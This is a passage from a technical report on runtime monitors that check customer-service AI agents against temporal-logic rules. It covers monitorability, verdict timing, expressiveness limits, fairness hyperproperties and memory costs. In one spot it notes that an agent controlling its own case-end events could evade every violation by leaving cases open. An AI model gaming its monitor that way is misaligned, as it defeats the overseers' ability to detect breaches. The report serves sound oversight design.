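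In the last two examples, an exception makes R4 look monitorable without making it more useful. The first exception settles the verdict if the shop shuts down, but until then the monitor provides no more information about complaints than it would without the exception. The second gives test sessions the verdict "satisfied" but leaves every other session undecided forever.

One practical advantage of the older definition is that rules that meet it still do when they are negated or combined with AND or OR. Weakly monitorable rules can lose the property when combined. "R4 applies unless the session is a test" and "R4 applies if the session is a test" are both weakly monitorable, but together they amount to R4, which isn't. Combining rules that meet the stricter definition can also produce one that doesn't, such as the export rule, which joins a safety rule and a guarantee rule with OR. Joining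 safety rules with AND, however, always gives another safety rule.

### Counting negations

Rule writers need a way to classify a formula without working through all its possible traces. Amara and colleagues provide a three-step method for MTL, based on counting negations.

1. Rewrite the formula so that UNTIL is its only temporal operator, apart from NEXT:
   - `EVENTUALLY p` becomes `true UNTIL p`.
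   - `ALWAYS p` becomes `NOT (true UNTIL (NOT p))`.
   - `p → q` becomes `NOT (p AND NOT q)`.
2. Ignore every NEXT and every UNTIL whose time window has a finite end.
3. For each remaining UNTIL, count the negations it lies under. If every count is odd, the formula is violation-monitorable. If every count is even, it is satisfaction-monitorable.

An UNTIL becomes true at a specific event, but without a deadline it may never become definitely false. When it becomes true, it helps satisfy the formula if it is under an even number of negations and helps violate it if the number is odd. A monitor can therefore detect satisfaction in finite time in the even case and violation in the odd case. An UNTIL with a deadline is definitely true or false once the deadline passes.

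After cancelling double negations, which doesn't affect whether a count is odd or even, R3 becomes

`NOT (true UNTIL (refund AND NOT (true UNTIL[0,24] confirm)))`

The first UNTIL in R3 has no window and lies under one negation. The second lies under two negations, but it doesn't count because its window is finite. The only UNTIL that counts is therefore under an odd number of negations, so R3 is violation-monitorable. It is not satisfaction-monitorable, because the agent could always pay another refund and fail to confirm it.

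R4 has the same structure without the window:

`NOT (true UNTIL (complaint AND NOT (true UNTIL answer)))`

Now both UNTILs count, the first with one negation and the second with two. R4 passes neither test because one number is odd and the other is even. Adding a deadline for the answer would remove the second UNTIL from the count.

If every UNTIL has a finite window, the test has none to count, so the formula is both violation- and satisfaction-monitorable. One such formula is `EVENTUALLY[0,1] verify`, which requires a verification in the first hour. The depth of nesting does not affect the test.

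Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary. R1 in the form `((NOT open) UNTIL verify) OR ALWAYS (NOT open)` fails, because its first UNTIL lies under no negations and the one hidden in the ALWAYS lies under one. But R1 is a safety rule, and an equivalent formula passes:

`NOT ((NOT verify) UNTIL open)`

This formula means that no order is opened before the first verification, and its only UNTIL is under one negation. An author whose formula fails the criterion should therefore try writing the rule another way before giving up on it. The criterion covers only future operators, but a rule that consists of ALWAYS followed by a condition on the past needs no counting, because every such rule is a safety rule.

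### What changes when a session ends

LTL3 treats every trace as the start of an infinite one. If a session can end, a monitor can use the four verdicts of Xiao and colleagues, who split "undecided" into two verdicts, depending on whether the trace would comply if it stopped now. The examples are from the shop's trace at hour 31.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently violated | No continuation can repair the breach | R1, since hour 5 |
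| Temporarily violated | A breach if the trace stops now, but a continuation could repair it | R4, because k1 has no answer |
| Temporarily satisfied | Compliant if the trace stops now, but a continuation could break the rule | R5 for customer c9, whose refunds total $700 |
| Permanently satisfied | No continuation can break the rule | "Close order o58 at some point" |

When the session ends, the trace can't continue, so each temporary verdict becomes final. If the shop's trace ended at hour 31, R4 would be violated. Amara and colleagues note that every property becomes monitorable over finished traces, so a monitor can always reach a verdict. However, some verdicts arrive only when the session ends.

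In Xiao and colleagues' system, an agent with an unanswered complaint would have the status ACTIVE during the session and FAIL if the session ended without an answer. Xiao and colleagues also prove that checking during the session and checking afterwards give the same result for safety rules if the rules' assumptions about the agent's environment hold. For R4 the results can differ, because only the check at the end can find a breach.

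Their proof defines safety over finished traces, and R3 is not a safety rule under that definition. A session can end with a confirmation outstanding and time left to send it, so the final verdict is "violated" even though R3 was not permanently violated at any earlier prefix. Over endless traces, R3 is a safety rule because every deadline eventually passes.

The result can depend on when the observation stops. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that flashes on and off forever and a rule that it must be on infinitely often. The temporary verdict is "satisfied" if the observation stops when the light is on and "violated" if it stops when the light is off, even though the light follows the rule. Similarly, in a busy complaints queue, an agent that answers every complaint within minutes still fails R4 if the trace stops just after a new complaint.

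On the shop's trace, R4 is satisfied if the session ends at hour 3, before any complaint, and violated if it ends at hour 5. The shop could also treat each complaint as a separate case. If closing order o58 ends c9's case, the agent breaks R4 at hour 31. If the case ends only when a manager marks the complaint as resolved, the verdict is still undecided.

It is best to make this choice explicit by logging an `end` event for each case and rewriting R4 as

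`ALWAYS (complaint → ((NOT end) WEAK UNTIL answer))`

This is a safety rule, and the agent breaks it when a case ends with its complaint unanswered. The `end` event should come from the case system or a scheduler, because if the agent decided when a case ended, it could avoid every violation by leaving cases open.

The event also has to occur in practice. Diekert and colleagues show that adding one new event name can make any property technically monitorable. If a rule allows only the old events, a monitor can wait for the new one and report a violation when it appears. They call this monitor "useless" because it reveals almost nothing about the original rule. An `end` event would be just as useless for R4 if no system logged it.

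Reaching a verdict is also harder when an agent process can crash without an `end` event. Amjad and colleagues report that if a trace can stop at any point without notice, a monitor is guaranteed to reach a final verdict only on rules that every trace satisfies or every trace violates. The run might contain no events, so the monitor would need to reach its verdict before receiving any. Logging crashes as endings avoids this problem, because the monitor then receives an event even when the agent fails.

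### Formula progression and late verdicts

The technique from the first section is called formula progression. After each event, the monitor updates the formula that the rest of the trace must still satisfy. If this formula simplifies to `false`, the monitor reports a violation, and if it simplifies to `true`, it reports satisfaction.

The timing of the verdict depends on the simplification. Take the earlier pair of rules that can conflict, one requiring an answer to every complaint and the other forbidding answers after a closure, as a single formula:

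`ALWAYS (complaint → EVENTUALLY answer) AND ALWAYS (close → ALWAYS (NOT answer))`

After a complaint and then a closure, the remaining formula contains both `EVENTUALLY answer` and `ALWAYS (NOT answer)`. No continuation satisfies both, so the prefix is bad. But a simplifier that applies only basic rules such as `p AND false = false` will not detect the contradiction. If the agent sends an answer, the second part becomes `false` and the monitor reports the violation late. If the agent never sends an answer, the same two parts remain after every event, and the monitor never reports the violation.

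Amjad and colleagues prove that formula progression gives exactly the LTL3 verdicts if the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true or always false. One slow way to recognise them is to translate the remaining formula and its negation into automata and check whether each automaton accepts at least one trace. With a weaker simplifier, the final verdicts are still correct but can come late. For MTL, the delay is sometimes unavoidable because no algorithm can always find the earliest possible verdict. Amara and colleagues' monitors therefore guarantee that a verdict comes eventually, but not that it comes at the first possible event.

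Progression can also make formulas grow exponentially. Amjad and colleagues cite two groups who found that simplifying formulas after each event kept them manageable in most practical cases. They also cite an earlier warning by Roşu and Havelund that some formulas grow exponentially even with simplification.

### The cost of deciding in advance

Instead of using progression, one can build the LTL3 monitor in advance, which also shows whether the formula is monitorable. The standard construction, as Diekert and colleagues describe it, runs two deterministic automata side by side. The first can keep running as long as some continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, and when it has no next state, the verdict is "violated". The second can keep running as long as some continuation violates the formula, so the verdict is "satisfied" when it has no next state. These monitors report a verdict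 at the earliest possible event.

In the worst case, the number of monitor states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as it is for the LTLf automata described earlier. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) notes that the construction ends by minimising the monitor, so no smaller one gives the same verdicts. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) reports that the bound is tight, so some formulas need monitors of that size.

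Deciding whether a formula is monitorable may be easier than building its monitor, but the exact difficulty is uncertain. For the older definition, *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) announced that the problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL, which would mean that memory polynomial in the formula's length is enough. But Diekert and colleagues treated the question as open in 2015, showing only that it is at least as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory and that exponential memory is enough. Bollig's 2026 lecture notes give the same two bounds. Deciding whether a formula is a safety property, the test for violation-monitorability, is PSPACE-complete. Deciding whether it is a liveness property takes exponential memory in the worst case.

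These bounds matter little when checking one handbook rule at a time, because a single rule's automaton usually has only a few states. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* ran two kinds of monitoring tool on 97 LTL formulas, including safety, precedence and response patterns, and both produced a monitor for every formula. But only 54 of the formulas were monitorable in both ordinary LTL and robust LTL, a variant with more truth values. Some of the others were not monitorable in ordinary LTL, so their LTL monitors could get stuck at "undecided".

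The fact that a tool built a monitor therefore doesn't show that the monitor will ever report anything. The author can check by looking for a path to a "violated" state in the finished automaton. R1's automaton has such a path from "unverified", but R4's has none because its only states are "nothing owed" and "answer owed".

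## What these logics cannot express or decide

R4 can be written as a formula, but a monitor can never report a breach of it while the trace continues. LTL cannot express some kinds of counting. A rule that compares two customers' sessions can be expressed in a richer logic, but neither session shows the breach on its own. When rules involve arithmetic on data, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a breach has become unavoidable.

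### Counting refunds

Suppose the log marks every refund as `audited` or `unaudited`, and ignore all other events. A ban on three unaudited refunds in a row is easy to write:

`ALWAYS (NOT (unaudited AND PREVIOUS (unaudited AND PREVIOUS unaudited)))`

LTL can ban three of the same event in a row with two PREVIOUS operators, and ten in a row with nine. But it has no formula for "audit every tenth refund" (refunds 10, 20, 30 and so on) if the shop may also audit other refunds.

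To see why, consider traces with i audited refunds followed by one unaudited refund. The unaudited one is number i + 1, so the trace breaks the rule when i is 19 but not when i is 18 or 20. An LTL formula that looks forward and contains m NEXT operators has the same truth value on all of these traces with i greater than m. The proof builds the formula up from its parts:

- An event name has the same value on all the traces, because they all begin with an audited refund.
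- NOT, AND and OR only combine values that are already the same.
- `NEXT p` evaluates p on a trace with one audited refund fewer, so each NEXT raises the limit by one.
- `p UNTIL q` does not raise the limit. Suppose we add an audited refund at the front. If q is true there, or p is false, the same holds at the old first event, so the result is the same. Otherwise the search moves on to the old first event and gives the old result.

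A formula with twelve NEXTs therefore cannot distinguish 18, 19 and 20 audited refunds. Adding NEXTs only raises the limit. Past operators do not help, because every LTL formula that uses them has an equivalent without them.

As Ho and colleagues explain, LTL has exactly the same expressive power as the first-order logic of order, whose formulas quantify over positions and compare which comes first. This general result goes back to Kamp in 1968. Over finished traces, both logics define the star-free languages. These are the sets of traces you can describe with single events, "or", "followed by" and "not", but without the regular-expression star, which means "any number of repetitions". The difference also shows in the smallest automaton for each rule. Audited refunds leave the automaton for "never ten in a row" in one state, but move the automaton for "every tenth" around a cycle of ten states.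 LTL can express a rule only if no repeated block of events produces such a cycle.

Whether LTL can express the rule depends on whether extra audits are allowed. If the shop audits every tenth refund and no others, LTL can express the rule, because each audit marks the point where the count restarts. The formula must require exactly nine unaudited refunds before each audit, counting from the previous audit or the start of the trace, and forbid ten unaudited refunds in a row. A rule writer should therefore check whether extra audits are allowed before looking for a stronger logic.

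Several extensions can express the rule that every tenth refund must be audited. The regular expression `(any{9} audited)* any{0,9}` describes the compliant traces, which consist of any number of ten-refund blocks that each end in an audited refund, then up to nine more refunds. Linear dynamic logic puts such patterns inside temporal operators and can express every rule that a finite automaton can check. The monitor stays small, with ten states for counting refunds and one for "violated".

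Another extension, described in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), lets a formula introduce an extra, hidden event name, `even`, that is true at the first position and then alternates between false and true. The formula can then refer to even positions, which LTL cannot single out. A shop can get the same effect without a new logic if its event mapping counts refunds and labels every tenth one. The rule that every tenth refund must be audited becomes `ALWAYS (tenth → audited)`. The counter needs its own tests, including one that checks whether the count carries over between sessions.

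LTL could express a rate such as "at least five of the last 100 refunds were audited", but only by listing the possible combinations of audited refunds. For rates in a rolling window, *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) recommends metric first-order logic with aggregation, as in the formula for R5, or a language for computing over data streams.

MTL, which adds time windows to temporal operators, is also less expressive than first-order logic with order and distances in time. Ho and colleagues close this gap for traces of timed events by using more general versions of UNTIL and SINCE and allowing fractions as window endpoints.

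### Delegation between agents

Suppose a support agent delegates a task to a research agent, which delegates part of it to a billing agent. The log records only `delegate` and `return`, and the rule is that every delegation must have a matching return. Checking this rule is equivalent to matching brackets, which no finite automaton can do for unlimited depth. There are 51 possible numbers of open delegations from 0 to 50, so an automaton with 50 states must be in the same state for two of them. It then gives the same verdict on whatever follows, although the two cases need different numbers of returns. Regular expressions and linear dynamic logic cannot express the rule either, because they can be translated into finite automata.

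A monitor can match returns to delegations with an unlimited counter if there is only one kind of delegation. If the log names the kind of agent, and each return must match the most recent open delegation, the monitor needs a stack, a memory that removes the latest entry first. The monitor needs only finite memory if the depth of delegation is limited.

The better solution is to give each delegation an identifier. Let `delegate(i,j)` mean that the agent working on task i hands out subtask j. The rule that no task may finish while one of its subtasks is open is then an ordinary MFOTL formula:

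`ALWAYS FORALL i, j. (return(i) → NOT ((NOT return(j)) SINCE delegate(i,j)))`

The monitor uses a table of open subtasks instead of a stack. The table also handles subtasks that run in parallel and finish in any order, which a stack would match to the wrong delegations.

### Rules that compare cases

Suppose two customers report the same fault in the same model of lamp, and the agent refunds one and refuses the other. Each session can comply with all seven of the shop's rules, yet together they break a rule to treat equal claims equally. Such a rule is a hyperproperty, which relates several executions of a system to one another. Finkbeiner credits Clarkson and Schneider with naming hyperproperties in 2008.

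HyperLTL extends LTL with variables for traces. With s and t standing for sessions, the rule has the form

`FORALL s, t. (ALWAYS same_claim(s,t) → ALWAYS same_outcome(s,t))`

A monitor can prove a breach from just two sessions, but it cannot prove compliance while more sessions can arrive. In the basic algorithm that Finkbeiner describes, the monitor stores all earlier sessions. When a new session starts, the monitor runs an automaton on every pair that includes it, so memory and work grow with the number of sessions.

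*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) shows when a monitor can avoid this growth. If all sessions must have the same outcome, the monitor can store the first session and compare every later one to it. If the outcome must be the same only for equal claims, the monitor has to remember the outcome for every different claim it has seen. For symmetric rules like this one, it can still compare each pair of sessions once instead of twice.

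HyperLTL suits agent sessions badly in one respect. It compares traces position by position and stops at the end of the shorter one, so one extra database lookup puts two otherwise identical sessions out of step. For many comparisons it is simpler to merge the sessions into a single trace and use MFOTL. If `decide(c,k,x)` records decision x on customer c's claim k, with k describing the claim in a standard form, the rule is

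`ALWAYS FORALL c, d, k, x, y. ((decide(c,k,x) AND ONCE decide(d,k,y)) → x = y)`

Two claims are rarely identical, so someone has to define which differences matter. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) uses a distance between inputs to do this. After each decision, its monitor lists every past case with a similar input but a dissimilar outcome, and human experts can then compare those cases with the new one.

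Merging does not help with every comparison. Suppose a rule requires every refusal by the agent to be matched by a case in which a human refused the same claim. An unmatched refusal is not yet a breach, because a match may come later, and the rule is never finally satisfied, because another refusal may arrive. Finkbeiner and colleagues report that most rules that mix "for every session" with "there is a session" are unmonitorable in this way when the number of sessions has no limit. If the monitor checks a fixed batch, such as all the sessions in one month, it can reach a verdict at the end.

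Deciding whether a rule is monitorable is PSPACE-complete for rules that use only "for every" or only "there is". For HyperLTL as a whole, with finite sessions that arrive one at a time, *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* cites a proof that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every formula.

A rule may require the agent to approve refunds at the same rate for new and old customers. This rule concerns probabilities, and no log strictly violates it because unequal rates in a log may be due to chance. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) replace the verdict with an estimate of the bias and an error bound, updated after every observation. To derive their bounds, they assume that the system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state.

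Some comparisons require a session that never took place. For example, a log does not show whether the agent would have refunded the same customer under a different name. An engineer can test this by replaying the session with the name changed and the tools simulated. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a similar test for a messaging app, in which replacing the real address book with an empty one must not change the visible output. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the input is the same. A test that requires identical output would raise false alarms, so the engineer has to compare refund rates over many replays instead.

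### A concert ticket that the agent can no longer choose

An anticipatory monitor reports a violation as soon as no continuation of the trace can repair it. The LTL3 monitors described earlier do this for formulas without data. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) extends the idea to rules that look up facts in a database and compare values from different events.

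In one example, a buyer agent receives offers for concert tickets and must bookmark the cheapest one for a particular concert. When an offer for that concert arrives, the agent must bookmark the offered ticket if it has no bookmark yet or if the new ticket is cheaper than the bookmarked one. Otherwise it must keep its current bookmark. The buyer also requires the final bookmark to be ticket t123.

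The table follows their trace, with a price of $98 for t123. The last two columns give the verdict on both requirements together.

| Event | Offer | Bookmark | Monitor of the prefix only | Anticipatory monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | t2, $100 | t2 | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | t1, another concert | t2 | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | t4, $110 | t2 | undecided | undecided |
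| 5 | t5, $95 | t5 | undecided | violated |
| End | | t5 | violated | violated |

At event 5 the agent follows its selection rule, but from then on it can only switch to tickets cheaper than $95, so it can never return to t123. The anticipatory monitor reports this immediately, while a monitor that judges only the observed prefix reports it only when the trace ends. If t123 cost $80, both would still report "undecided" at event 5.

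Gianola and colleagues' method works backwards from the endings that comply with the rule. To end with ticket t123, the agent must have it bookmarked at the last event. One event earlier, the agent must have already bookmarked t123, had no bookmark, or bookmarked a more expensive ticket that it could exchange for t123. Going back another event gives the same condition, so the calculation stops. An automaton tracks the temporal part of the rule, and a solver for logic and arithmetic simplifies the conditions. At run time, the monitor only has to check whether the current bookmark meets the resulting condition.

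The method assumes that recorded facts stay fixed. New tickets can appear with new prices, but the price of t123 cannot drop. If the seller could cut it to $90, the violation at event 5 would not be final.

### Why arithmetic makes the problem undecidable

The backward calculation does not always stop. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can compute the correct verdict for every formula that combines LTLf with linear arithmetic across events. Linear arithmetic allows adding values, multiplying them by constants and comparing the results.

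The proof uses a very simple kind of computer that has two counters. Its instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one or test for zero, and this is enough to simulate any program. In the formula, each event records the current line of the program and the values x and y of the counters. The instruction "on line 3, add one to x and go to line 5" becomes

`line = 3 AND next_line = 5 AND next_x = x + 1 AND next_y = y`

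The whole formula requires the trace to start on the program's first line, follow one of its instructions at every step and eventually reach the last line. A trace that satisfies the formula exists if and only if the program reaches its last line. Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it does.

A monitor that was always right could determine whether the program ends by determining whether the formula can be satisfied. Given the formula with NEXT in front of it and one arbitrary event, the monitor would return "temporarily violated" if some continuation satisfies the formula and "permanently violated" if none does.

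The theorem rules out a tool that handles every rule, but many rules can still be monitored. Felli and colleagues show that monitoring is always possible when the formula compares only values within the same event. Formulas that compare values across events can also be monitored if the comparisons use only "equal", "less than" and their negations. A rule that requires a minimum difference, for example that each bid be at least $5 above the last, belongs to a class for which no general method exists.

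Gianola and colleagues identify four classes with a read-only database for which their procedure always finishes:

- **Lookups without cycles and no arithmetic.** A ticket leads to a concert, but no chain of lookups returns to a ticket. A lookup from an employee to their manager does not qualify, because the manager is also an employee and the chain could continue forever.
- **Lookups without cycles, plus comparisons of numbers.** The formula may test whether one price is lower than another but may not add prices. The ticket example belongs here.
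- **Lookups with a limited number of results.** Cycles are allowed if the database's rules guarantee that repeated lookups produce only a fixed number of different values.
- **Bounded lookback.** Full linear arithmetic is allowed if each condition depends on values from a fixed number of recent steps. The ticket example fails this test because the current bookmark depends on a chain of comparisons with no fixed length.

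These classes exclude running totals, because each total is the previous total plus a new amount. Suppose the refunds on an order must add up to exactly the approved sum when the case closes. Refunds are never negative, so once the total exceeds the approved sum, the rule can no longer be satisfied, but the theorems do not guarantee that a tool will detect this. The rule's author can work this out by hand and add a second rule that the total must never exceed the approved sum. An ordinary monitor then reports an overpayment immediately.

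Gianola and colleagues tested a prototype, MONTHE, on 21 formulas with five traces each. The ticket rule took 1.3 seconds for all five traces, and 2.9 seconds with the requirement about t123. Nineteen of the formulas took less than seven seconds each. The other two described the complete behaviour of a system and took 121 and 158 seconds, almost all spent building the automaton. Monitoring never took more than two seconds. The automaton can be built in advance, so these times are promising for rules of moderate size. But they do not show how the tool would perform on a busy shop's log, because the paper does not give the lengths of the traces.

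### What a prefix-only monitor gives up

MonPoly and similar MFOTL tools avoid the undecidable problem by evaluating the formula on the recorded events instead of considering every possible continuation. For operators that look forward, they wait until the window has passed. Each event requires a finite calculation, even when the formula includes sums and comparisons that an anticipatory monitor could not handle.

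The delay affects rules whose future requirements have become impossible to meet, as with the choice of t123, and pairs of rules that can no longer both be satisfied. Both kinds of monitor can report a breach of a rule about the past, such as R1, R2 or R5, when it happens.

### Whether a rulebook is consistent

A rulebook is consistent if at least one trace complies with all its rules. Checking consistency is only useful if the trace must include some work, since an agent that does nothing complies with most prohibitions. An author can add a requirement such as "the agent eventually pays a refund" and check whether any trace still complies. An algorithm can always decide this for LTL rules.

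No algorithm can test every rulebook for consistency if the rules can use arithmetic across events. Such rules could contain the instructions of a two-counter program, so the algorithm would also have to determine which of these programs end, which no algorithm can do. Variables cause the same difficulty even without arithmetic, because MFOTL contains ordinary first-order logic, and no algorithm can decide for every first-order formula whether some finite collection of facts satisfies it. Finkbeiner reports that consistency is also undecidable for HyperLTL formulas in which "for every trace" comes before "there is a trace". It is decidable for formulas with the opposite order, though this may take exponential memory. When all the trace quantifiers are of one kind, deciding consistency is no harder than for LTL.

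For rules over finite traces with whole-number data, a program that tries all traces in order of size will eventually find a compliant one if it exists. If none exists, the search may never end, and stopping it early does not prove that the rules conflict, because an untried trace might comply. Practical conflict checks therefore limit the size of the traces or the kinds of rules they accept.

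## Estimating the memory and time a monitor needs

Without variables, monitoring R1 takes one stored bit, however long the trace gets. A monitor for a rule with variables also has to store data values, and *Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties* notes that their number can grow without limit as the trace gets longer. For R2, these values are the orders that managers have approved. After the approval at hour 2, the monitor has to store o41, because a large refund for that order could come an hour later or next year.

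Parametric monitoring means checking one rule separately for every value it ranges over. The main tools store the values as many small monitors, as tables or as compressed truth tables. This choice affects which rules a tool accepts and how much memory it needs.

### Trace slicing

Trace slicing divides a trace by data value and then removes the data, so that an ordinary monitor without variables can check each part. Someone writing a rule about orders writes it as if only one order existed, then declares the order a parameter. JavaMOP, a tool for monitoring Java programs, works this way. Roşu and Chen set out the theory in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011).

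For R2, the event mapping first reduces approvals to `approve(o)` and refunds above $500 to `large_refund(o)`. The shop's trace then has two slices:

- **o41:** `approve`, `large_refund`
- **o58:** `large_refund`

Order o42 has no slice because its only refund was $450. The rule `ALWAYS (large_refund → ONCE approve)` holds for o41's slice but not for o58's. Under the definition in *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (2017), a trace complies only if every slice does, so this trace violates R2.

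An online monitor does not have to store the slices. Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, describe an algorithm that updates the small monitors event by event. Suppose refunds also include the customer, while approvals still name only the order. When `large_refund(c7,o41)` arrives, the program takes three steps:

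1. List the event's own values, (c7, o41), and every combination of them with earlier values that does not contradict them.
2. For each combination that has no monitor yet, create one by copying the state of the existing monitor with the most matching values. The monitor for (c7, o41) copies the state of the monitor for o41, which already includes the approval.
3. Pass the event's name to each of these monitors and report any violation.

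Without the copying, the new monitor would start with no approval and raise a false alarm.

Roşu and Chen allow parameters only at the front of a rule, so slicing has no direct way to express "some manager". A slice leaves out any event with values beyond its own. If approvals kept the manager's name, the slice for o41 alone would contain the refund but not the approval, and the monitor would report a violation. To avoid this, the rule's author has to remove the manager's name in the event mapping. MarQ, another slicing tool, uses quantified event automata. Havelund, Peled and Ulus describe these automata in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs* as an attempt to make slicing more expressive.

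Slicing has the advantage of working with any kind of small monitor. Shen and colleagues' tool, PyMOP, accepts context-free grammars as well as temporal logic, so it can match each delegation with its return, however deeply the delegations are nested.

### Tables

MonPoly and VeriMon keep a table for each part of the formula, as in the earlier example with R2. Most of these tables are temporary, but the table for ONCE has to last from one event to the next. Basin, Krstić and colleagues, in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, work through a rule with the same structure as R2. If approvals expire after 30 days (720 hours), the condition in R2 becomes `ONCE[0,720] EXISTS m. approve(m,o)`, and the monitor stores each approved order with the time of its latest approval. At every event it does the following:

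1. List the orders that a manager approves at this event.
2. Delete the rows that are more than 720 hours old and any old rows for the orders just listed. Then add those orders with the current time.
3. List the refunds above $500 at this event.
4. Remove the refunds whose order is in the table. Any that remain are violations.

On the shop's trace, the monitor adds the row (o41, 2) to the table at hour 2. It uses that row to confirm that the $620 refund at hour 3 is allowed, and deletes the row at the first event after hour 722.

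The operations are the same as in a database. AND joins two tables on their shared variables, AND NOT removes the rows that have a match in the second table, and EXISTS deletes a column. Because rows keep their values, tables also support amounts, sums and time windows, which R5 needs.

The monitor can then discard the log, because the tables replace it. Chowdhury and colleagues used synthetic traces to compare the speed of their monitor with that of a program that searched the stored log each time. Their monitor was 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast on rules from US health privacy law, but at most 1.5 times as fast on rules from financial privacy law. Building a table wastes time if the monitor never uses it to check a later event.

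### Decision diagrams

DejaVu uses the bit loop for past formulas from earlier in the report, but replaces each bit with a binary decision diagram that represents a set of values. It gives each new value the next binary number, so with three bits per order, o41 becomes 000 and o58 becomes 001. A diagram takes a bit string and returns 1 if the value belongs to the set. At hour 6, the parts of R2 accept these strings:

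| Part of the formula | Strings accepted |
|---|---|
| `large_refund(o)` | 001 |
| `ONCE approve(o)` | 000 |
| `NOT ONCE approve(o)` | all except 000 |
| `large_refund(o) AND NOT ONCE approve(o)` | 001 |

The last row identifies o58 as the violation. DejaVu can allow negation anywhere because NOT only has to swap the diagram's 0 and 1 results. The strings from 010 to 111 stand for orders that have not appeared yet. At least one string has to stay unused. Otherwise, once eight orders had used all the strings and each had an approval, the monitor would wrongly rule out any order without one.

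A diagram is small when the set it represents has a simple pattern. With 20 bits, DejaVu can number about a million orders. If managers have approved exactly the first 1,024, the diagram only checks that the ten leading bits are 0, which takes ten nodes. If the approvals are scattered at random among the numbers, the diagram is much larger. DejaVu also needs a lookup table from actual order numbers to bit strings, and this table gains an entry for every new order, however small the diagram is.

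| Method | Suitable rules | Unsuitable rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trace slicing | The order of events for one record, such as R1, or R2 without the manager | Totals, or "some manager" inside a rule |
| Tables | Amounts, sums and time windows, such as R2, R3 and R5 | Formulas that fail the safe-range condition |
| Decision diagrams | Past rules with many stored values and free use of negation | Sums, "less than", or complicated relations between pairs of values |

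### How cost grows with the number of variables

For slicing a stored log, Shen and colleagues give a running time proportional to n × m, where n is the number of events and m is the number of possible combinations of values. If a rule has k variables and each can take d values, m can be as high as d^k. Three variables with 1,000 possible values each allow a billion combinations.

The other methods have similar limits. A table with k columns can hold up to d^k rows, and Havelund and colleagues note that a diagram can grow to the product of the numbers of values its variables take. Basin and colleagues proved that, under one further restriction, their 2008 monitor uses memory at most polynomial in the number of different data values in the trace. This is reassuring for a fixed rule, but the exponent can rise with each variable added to the rule.

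Most rules stay far below the limit because events supply values for several variables at once. A table filled from one kind of event gains at most one row for each matching event. If 1,000 customers place one order each, refunds can involve only 1,000 customer-order pairs out of a million possible combinations. Shen and colleagues ran 73 rules at once on the tests of 1,463 Python projects and counted an average of 12,342 events and 3,845 monitors per project, or about one monitor for every three events. But only 12 of the 73 rules related several types of object, so these figures are weak evidence about rules with many variables.

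The full product does arise when a formula combines lists that share no variable, and the estimate below includes such a rule.

### An estimate for one firm

Suppose a firm's agents handle 10,000 sessions a day with 20 events each, and about 500 sessions are open at any time. The firm has 500,000 customers. Each day its managers approve 1,000 orders, no order twice, and its agents pay 2,000 refunds. If a stored row takes 100 bytes, including its share of the index, the shop's rules need roughly the following memory:

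| Rule | What the monitor stores | Rows | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, separately for each session | Verified customers in open sessions | 500 | 0.05 MB |
| R1, across all sessions | Every customer ever verified | up to 500,000 | 50 MB |
| R2, approvals expire after 30 days | Orders approved in the last 30 days | 30,000 | 3 MB |
| R2, approvals never expire | Every order ever approved | 365,000 after a year | 36.5 MB |
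| R3 | Refunds from the last 24 hours | 2,000 | 0.2 MB |
| R5 | Refunds from the last 30 days | 60,000 | 6 MB |

With a 30-day expiry, the memory needed for R2 levels off at 3 MB. Without one, it grows by 36.5 MB a year, because any approved order might still receive a refund. A laptop could handle either. For a firm 100 times as large, memory use would stay at 300 MB with the expiry but exceed 36 GB after ten years without it.

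The monitoring tool itself also takes memory. On timed rules without variables, *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) measured 4 or 5 MB for MonPoly and 45 to 69 MB for Reelay, which Ulus developed. Widening the rules' time limits from 10 to 1,000 units made almost no difference to memory use. The tool could therefore take more memory than the data for most of this firm's rules.

An extra variable may add little to the memory a monitor needs. `EXISTS m. ONCE approve(m,o)` means the same as the condition in R2, `ONCE EXISTS m. approve(m,o)`, but it makes the monitor store the manager as well as the order. With one approval per order, the table still has 365,000 rows after a year, each slightly longer. With 40 managers, the table could in theory reach 14.6 million rows, but only if every manager approved every order.

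Now suppose the firm also bans refunds to customers on a watch list for products under recall. A violation is any pair of values that satisfies

`refund(c,p) AND (ONCE watch(c) AND ONCE recall(p))`

The conditions in brackets share no variable, so a tool that evaluates them as written pairs every watched customer with every recalled product. With 5,000 customers and 300 products, that makes 1.5 million rows, or 150 MB. If the rule's author adds `ONCE flag(b)` inside the brackets to limit the ban to payments into one of 200 flagged bank accounts, the table grows to 300 million rows, or 30 GB.

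The author can avoid this by moving the brackets:

`((refund(c,p,b) AND ONCE watch(c)) AND ONCE recall(p)) AND ONCE flag(b)`

Each join now starts from the current refund, and the monitor stores only the three lists, which total 5,500 rows. Moving the brackets does not help the slicing algorithm described above, because that algorithm combines every watched customer with every recalled product as their events arrive.

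### Discarding data that no longer matters

In the estimate, R1 needs 500 rows if the monitor can discard a customer's row when the session ends, and up to 500,000 if it cannot. An expiry period reduces the number of rows for R2 in the same way. If a rule has neither a session end nor an expiry period, the rule's author needs another way to signal that the monitor can discard a row.

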